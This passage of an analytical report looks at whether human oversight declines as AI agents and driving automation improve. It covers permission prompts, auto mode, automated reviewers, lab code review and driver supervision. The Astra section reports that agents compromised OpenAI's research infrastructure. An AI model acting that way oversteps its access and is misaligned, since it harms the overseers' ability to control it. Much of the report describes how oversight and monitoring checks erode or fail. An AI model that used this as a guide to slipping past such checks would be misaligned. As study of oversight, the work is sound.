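The 70 and 20 per cent figures are averages for the whole period, so they can't show whether users left more planning decisions to the agents as the models improved. They also leave out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Including it would presumably reduce the human share of decisions, perhaps by a lot.

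Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27 per cent over the seven months. The estimates are coarse, and a job's price doesn't measure the damage a mistake in it would do. But they suggest that people gave better models more valuable work, which is one reason a firm might keep checking their work even as errors become rarer.

### Routine approval and standing permissions

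Users now rarely refuse a coding agent's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal. As with the interventions by Anthropic's staff, the figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

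Users rejected the agent's plans more often, 39 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the division of decisions in the June study. People seem to judge what the agent is going to do much more than the individual commands it uses to do it.

Many users have also set their agents to skip permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything, including deleting files or sending data elsewhere. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

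A company's employees could therefore rarely be asked for permission, even if the product they use asks by default. This supports the view that a check can exist officially without working in practice. It also shows that users remove checks for their own convenience, without a rival firm forcing them to.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. This matters because code review can't catch actions that leave no trace in the finished code. For example, if an agent sent a file of passwords to a website, a reviewer could read every line of the resulting program and never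 find out.

The survey is also discouraging about whether people match their supervision to the risk:

- Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.
- Those who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, at 70 per cent compared with 43 per cent.
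- Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, though the link with incidents remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions because they were incomplete, hurried, duplicated or otherwise suspect. One advantage of the survey is that it is independent of any AI company.

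How much autonomy developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the type of work. When respondents rated this autonomy for 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation and differences between activities explained 2.1 per cent. Under both the competition argument and the design view, one would expect the activity to matter more, because some kinds of work are easier to automate and some are riskier. But the categories are broad, and a single one can cover work with very different risks, such as testing a game and testing a pacemaker.

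Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they adjusted their scrutiny to an action's risk and scope, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions and access to sensitive data. People may describe their decisions as more deliberate than they are, but Wu and colleagues found a hint of the same caution. The share of developers who often approved requests without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for internet and external tool access, at 36 per cent.

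Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A product that learned from a tired user's clicks would permanently allow actions the user had approved without paying attention. Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve this either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions than case-by-case approval or review by a model did.

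### The change of default in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing a default that asked before most actions. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, lists auto mode as the starting point for the terminal and a popular code editor on current versions, regardless of plan. Users can still choose another mode:

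| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files and take a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and carry out common file operations |
| Plan | Explore the project and propose changes before making any |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the automated check |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check |

The change greatly increased how long agents work alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Vorwerck published the figure a week before the new default took effect, so it presumably reflects people who had chosen auto mode, and they may have been giving the agent longer jobs anyway. Still, the ninefold difference between settings is much larger than the near-doubling of the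 longest turns over three months of model improvements.

Competition was part of the motive. Anthropic argued that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours, and it advertised the extra code that customers produced. Better models made the old approval prompts a bigger bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. But Anthropic also argued that the prompts did little good, citing the experiment in which its testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. That evidence suggests the new default removed many human approvals but little effective oversight.

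The change also supports the design view, because Anthropic made it for nearly everyone at once by changing a default setting. Anthropic could have kept the old default with the same models, or introduced the new one with weaker models. The new default's automated check also relies on a model, though, and might have worked less well with a weaker one.

Some customers who use auto mode still approve actions manually when mistakes would be serious. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work himself before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto manually approves each file or network operation when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic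 chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples are evidence that people can match oversight to risk but don't establish that most people do.

These customers also moved from approving an agent's actions as it works to reviewing the results afterward. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes in the morning. Nobody watched the agent overnight, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone put the changes into use without reading them.

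### Approval in Codex and Dots

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can edit only certain files and can't use the internet. Users originally had to approve actions outside the sandbox themselves or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option that OpenAI added in April, in which a separate agent approves or denies those actions.

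OpenAI gives an example of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex, with a reviewing agent handling approval requests. Codex carried out 9,280 of the actions inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask a person about the other three. With manual approval, people would have faced all 720 requests. In general, OpenAI found that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewing agent than with manual approval.

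Most of the control in this example comes from the sandbox, which limits what the agent can do however capable it is. Supporters of the design view favour this kind of restriction, and it doesn't take up anyone's attention. But users find it frustrating. Trębacz and colleagues report that some responded by giving Codex full access or writing very broad standing rules, as Claude Code users did.

A high approval rate is by itself poor evidence that users are complacent. Anthropic takes users' 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that they click without reading, but the automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approves around 99 per cent of requests. When nearly all requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

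Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that OpenAI should aim for a future in which agents can have the same permissions as employees. That goal would make the link between greater capability and less oversight a deliberate policy, since agents would first have to become trustworthy enough. Competition may partly explain why two leading companies introduced automated approval within months of each other, but both also faced the same complaint from users.

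OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are an example of how approval works outside programming. Futurism reported that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as sending an email or submitting an order. Dots have more flexible rules. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their dot can do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Users can also review a dot's work and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

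Permission also depends on the type of action. According to Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a dot that hasn't been asked for anything looks for ways to help by reading the user's connected apps with tools that can't change them. In one case from OpenAI's launch announcement, a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The dot made a planning decision of the kind that Claude Code users mostly keep for themselves, but the user decided whether to send the invoice. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar range of settings for connected apps, from asking before every action to approving low-risk ones automatically.

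When OpenAI gave its Dots agents a digital wallet in November 2026, it required users to review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The check applies to each purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). In the scenario *AI 2027*, users gradually stop approving small purchases from 2025 onwards. Users of this product still had to approve them in late 2026, although Dots could already do most of the work of shopping. This favours the design view for now, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the change described in *AI 2027* may only have been delayed.

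## Human review of AI work inside software companies and AI laboratories

AI companies use their strongest models before they sell them, so if greater capability leads to less oversight, the decline should appear early among their own staff. Company records also cover review that happens after a programmer's session with an agent ends. To change shared software, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can read, question and approve before they become part of the product.

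### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company didn't cap staff spending on AI tools. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

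Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Initially | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
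| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Human review fell as a share of the work but grew in total. Given these shares and the growth in volume, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Measured by the total amount of review, oversight increased, even though any particular change was less likely to have been checked by a person.

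The drop in comments is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong, and better code would give reviewers less to comment on. However, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed amount of careful reading and to have approved much of the rest without it. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

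The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. So the company may have dropped reviews that were catching very little, or it may have let in faults that nobody has found yet.

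### Why people reviewed a smaller share

The decline in human review in He and colleagues' data seems to have come more from a shortage of time than from trust in the AI's code. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved changes more readily because an AI had written them. Part of the decline also came from the company's decision, late in the study, to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

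The study can't show whether better models caused the decline, because Anthropic released three important models during a period when staff were also using AI much more each month. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did.

Capability probably still mattered indirectly, because a much weaker model couldn't have written most of the company's code. Better models can reduce oversight by producing more work than people can read, even if no one becomes complacent. A firm could counter this by training more reviewers or accepting less output.

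*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80 per cent for those with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people were responsible for it.

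The largest decline in human review was among "fleet operators", the contributors who relied most heavily on agents. People reviewed about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later reviewed less than 30 per cent. Their work was already getting less review than average before they had agents. The decline is the most direct evidence that review shrinks where people use AI most, although it comes from public projects, not the laboratories' private code. By the end of the period, the analysis found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests. That figure is a minimum, so some of the work counted as human was probably AI-assisted.

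*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that when people worked with AI, contributors who weren't responsible for the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members of the project. Without AI, these contributors waited longer than core members. The pattern with AI is close to the opposite of reserving lighter review for contributors a project knows well, which might be reasonable. Contributors who weren't responsible for the code submitted about two thirds of the pull requests that people made with AI, and most of those they submitted closed without any explicit review. They may have been making smaller or safer changes, a possibility the study leaves for later research.

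### What automated review adds

Reviewers also use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, suggests that a growing number of pull requests may push teams to adopt AI review. The survey results suggest that AI more often assists human reviewers than replaces them. Of the developers surveyed, 79 per cent had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether an AI's comments were valid. Only 13 to 23 per cent, depending on the use, let AI produce review comments autonomously.

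A quarter of the developers used AI to decide which changes most needed their attention. This could help them spend their limited time on the riskiest code, but it could also keep them from seeing a problem, as could the computer-made shortlists described earlier.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a version of Claude checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws as a standard step before they can merge. Anthropic estimated from past failures of claude.ai that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. The company's existing checks had missed those bugs, so this would have been an improvement, though the other two thirds would still have reached users.

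The estimate may not apply to Anthropic's current code. The company describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed in code they had written, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. An automated reviewer based on a similar model may miss the same kinds of mistakes that Claude does. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much of its engineers' time the reviewer saves.

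Laboratories can also find errors after releasing the work. OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Late review did little harm in this case, because a mathematician can discard a faulty argument. Late review would be much less adequate for an agent with access to a laboratory's computers.

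### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily more useful. But somebody still has to read the extra code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up.

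Anthropic's staff are also correcting Claude less often. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session in late 2025 was part of a longer trend. Anthropic has since reported that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

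The rise in success is weaker evidence that Claude improved than it appears. A separate Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If staff stopped noticing some of the agent's mistakes, they would correct it less, and the judge might record more successes. Better work probably still explains much of the trend, because Claude has improved a great deal on tests with fixed answers. Neither figure shows what share of Claude's remaining mistakes the staff catch.

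Some of Anthropic's employees describe losing touch with their work. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only anecdotes, but they resemble Bainbridge's account of operators who have to take over a process they no longer keep track of.

### How much help OpenAI's agents need

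OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. The Rundown AI gives a later figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, from a second OpenAI report in November.

At these rates, people can't watch everything the agents do. A researcher who spent the whole day watching could give each agent workday about two and a half hours of attention at the August rate, and less than an hour and a half at the later one. Some of the running time needs no attention, such as when an agent is waiting for an experiment to finish. But more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, so they must have relied mostly on occasional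 interventions and checking results.

Those interventions were still common in long tasks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Among Anthropic's API customers, by contrast, humans were less involved in agents' complex work. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents failed because nobody intervened.

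Agents have since needed less help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report, estimates how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved over this period, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varies so much between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If monitoring made up a fifth of a team's delegated tasks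 and inference programming made up the rest, the agents would succeed at about 36 per cent overall. If monitoring grew to two fifths, the success rate would rise to about 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

As with the purchase orders, an average is a poor guide to what needs checking. A researcher who relied on the overall success rate would trust the agents' monitoring too little and their inference code too much.

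People at OpenAI, like Claude Code's users, have handed coding agents much more of the execution than the planning. They still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced there, and the researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised their research judgement.

### Writing code and working without a person

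An AI system can write most of a company's code and still need human help. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's assessment of one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from start to finish. It concluded that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet a person had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

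Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

| Company and date | What the figure measures | Share |
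|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development led by Claude | 26% |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that no person steered or contributed to | About 12% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 46% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't show which laboratory's agents have the most autonomy. They also don't measure how often people review the agents' work. An engineer might carefully inspect a change that an agent made without any steering, or might steer an agent for an hour and then merge its code without reading it.

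The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work, but the engineer could still block the fix. A forecaster who counted only who did the work would miss that approval. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how much research AI performs separately from how well people oversee its agents. Publishing both figures regularly would let readers see whether oversight falls as AI does more of the research.

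### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its control of Astra, its most capable model, for two reasons. The first was that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, after discovering this, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training models, then restored it with significant extra restrictions.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened the research environments and extended its monitoring of them. Some other research resumed under tighter controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

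The second reason was the model's capability. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The company then required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent.

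In August, OpenAI restricted Astra after finding that it might be more capable, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that more capable systems necessarily get less oversight. The July restrictions are weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have responded similarly to a less capable model that had compromised the same systems. Both decisions also fit the design view, since OpenAI chose to give up some use of its best model while competing with other laboratories.

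The restrictions mostly limited where Astra could run and what its agents could access. Astra's autonomy fell and monitoring expanded, but human review may have stayed the same. OpenAI's account doesn't show that people read more of Astra's work or caught more of its mistakes.

When researchers lost access to Astra for some work, they moved computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent. This offset about 85 per cent of the decline in Astra-class use. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power before the change, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

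This made caution less of a disadvantage than the competition argument implies, because OpenAI could restrict one model and keep nearly all its computers busy. It also shifted more work to models outside the new Astra restrictions. If one of those models became nearly as capable as Astra, OpenAI would have to extend the restrictions to it, and researchers would have fewer useful alternatives.

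## Supervision of driver assistance and driverless cars

Companies have put similar driving technology on the road under very different supervision. The owner of a Tesla has to watch the road while the car steers, but Tesla's robotaxis use closely related software to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Automated cars also have a longer record than AI agents, including studies of what drivers do when they are supposed to be supervising.

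### Tesla's supervised software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible however well the car drives. By December 2026 it had 1.7 million paying users, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's shareholder meeting. Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November and says it handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version, but owners still have to supervise it.

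Over the same years, Tesla both tightened and loosened its checks on driver attention. Its older system, Autopilot, originally checked only for slight force from the driver on the steering wheel. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. In 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered away, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was not appropriate for software that let drivers do so much, and that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

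Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling more than two million cars for a software update. Teslarati reported that the update added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from motorways or near traffic lights, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Some updated cars still crashed, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update worked, according to Quartz.

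In 2024 Tesla began relying mainly on a camera inside the car to check where drivers were looking, and stopped asking attentive drivers to nudge the wheel. The camera may have been a better check as well as a less annoying one. Tesla more clearly loosened supervision in December 2025, when Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the latest version of the software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. He had said a month earlier that Tesla would look at its safety statistics first. This fits coupling well, since the company relaxed a check because it thought the software had become safer. Texting while driving remained illegal in most of the United States.

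Drivers have also used the software on harder roads. City driving rose from 36 per cent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42 per cent in its report the following October, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Tesla's own figures show that cars using the software have a ninth as many major accidents as the American average. But these figures measure the software and its driver together, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone.

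### What drivers do while the car steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied 29 volunteers over four weeks of ordinary driving in a Volvo with a level 2 system called Pilot Assist. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. They were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time while using it.

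This study came fairly close to comparing drivers' behaviour before and after an improvement. During three years of data collection, software updates improved first the cars' steering and then their attention reminders, dividing the volunteers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of their month. The third group, which had both updates, was about equally distracted throughout. But the groups contained different people, and the researchers had changed how they recruited volunteers, so they couldn't tell whether the software caused the difference.

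In an earlier study of the same system, drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The system stayed the same, so its capability can't explain the change. Familiarity is the more likely cause, as in the laboratory studies of complacency.

Attention reminders can train drivers to respond to the reminder without becoming more attentive. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how quickly they had to respond, but they were looking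 away and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder.

Drivers did respond to the warnings, usually within about three seconds. In about half of the warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so a warning didn't always mean the driver was inattentive.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that a supervising driver may do little to prevent a collision. Both involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, killing three people, and neither driver tried to brake, according to CBT News. The NTSB (2026), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes. It also found that one driver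 was impaired by alcohol, so overreliance wasn't the only cause of that crash. The agency recommended better driver monitoring and federal performance standards.

Crash investigations overstate how often supervision fails because they leave out cases where the driver brakes in time. Insurance data avoids this problem by covering all insured cars of a given model. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence from crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president compared the technology to power windows. The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years, so it may not apply to Tesla's newer software. The findings suggest that a computer and a supervising driver together aren't necessarily safer than a driver alone.

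### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene if necessary. In January 2026 Musk announced that cars there had begun carrying passengers without these employees. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without them until August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

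The service expanded quickly after that. Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). By December the total was 10 million, and the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). These totals include only miles driven without a monitor, so they don't show whether some cars in the newer cities still carry one.

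Tesla took the monitors out before it could have much direct evidence of how the cars would do without them. In July the company's head of AI said the cars had had "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Human drivers in the parts of Austin where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's estimate. At that rate, and if crashes occur independently, the probability of driving *m* million miles without one is:

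e^(−3.25*m*)

An average driver would have about a 29 per cent chance of a clean record over 380,000 miles, and so could easily have matched Tesla's. Over a million miles, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Tesla has since reported that nobody was injured in its unsupervised service between 22 January and 18 October, by which time the cars had driven well over a million miles. This is fairly good evidence that they cause fewer injuries than average drivers, although Tesla's cars may drive on easier streets. The evidence came months after Tesla decided to start removing the monitors.

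Tesla had other evidence in January, including years of supervised driving. But a human driver's corrections prevent some of the crashes that would show how the software performs on its own, so a company that wants to remove the last human supervisor from the car has to extrapolate to some extent.

### Waymo's route

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and never sold a driver-assistance system for customers to supervise. It put its own test drivers behind the wheel and removed them one area at a time. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating without drivers in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026.

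A Waymo car can drive itself only within an area that the company has mapped and tested. Waymo can therefore remove the driver in one city without having to show that the car can drive itself everywhere. A car that is driverless in Phoenix may need a driver in a city where it has never driven. Waymo's first cars in Munich would not drive themselves, despite the company's long record in the United States, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026).

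A forecast based on the software's general skill would have been wrong about supervision in Munich. Someone who believes in coupling could reasonably reply that the cars are less capable there because they don't yet know the city's streets and road customs, but this makes capability depend on the place as well as the car.

Waymo also disagrees with Tesla about how to reach driverless cars, and calls the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's robotaxis are some evidence against Waymo's view, since they grew out of Tesla's driver-assistance software. But Waymo has much more evidence than Tesla that its cars are safe without a driver.

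By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

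The counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The first row is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes they thought an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than people did and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes, the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than people's in Austin, where there was little data.

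The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. During the period, Waymo's cars didn't use motorways, which account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The second limit affects the injury figures but not the overall 68 per cent.

The two comparisons are good evidence that a car with nobody in the driver's seat can be safer than an average driver, but they don't show whether a safety driver would make a Waymo car safer still. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation, but the study doesn't include the supervised mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

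### Who decides when the driver can look away

A carmaker's choice of which system to sell determines who pays for a crash. At level 2, the carmaker can usually argue that the driver should have been watching. That argument is much weaker once the carmaker tells the driver not to watch.

This can make supervision change abruptly even when the technology improves smoothly. Suppose a car travels 10,000 miles a year, its average crash costs $100,000, and customers would pay an extra $1,000 a year for a car they didn't have to watch. If the car would crash every 200,000 miles without supervision, accepting liability would cost the maker $5,000 a year. If it would crash only once every two million miles, the cost would be $500. The maker should refuse liability in the first case and accept it in the second. The maker would break even at one crash per million miles, and until the car reaches that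 rate, years of improvement may not change the driver's duties.

Capability matters in this example because the maker would never reach the switching point without it. Legal costs and what customers will pay also matter, and the maker can reach that point sooner by restricting where the car drives.

Level 3 cars, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request, can be unattractive to both carmakers and buyers. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in two American states soon after, and accepted responsibility for the car's driving while the system was on. The American version worked only in motorway traffic at up to 40 miles per hour. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave the system out of its revised S-Class because of high costs and low demand. IIHS described level 3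 vehicles as "very rare" in July 2026. Carmakers haven't given up on the idea, though. A headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for Ford's first system that lets drivers look away.

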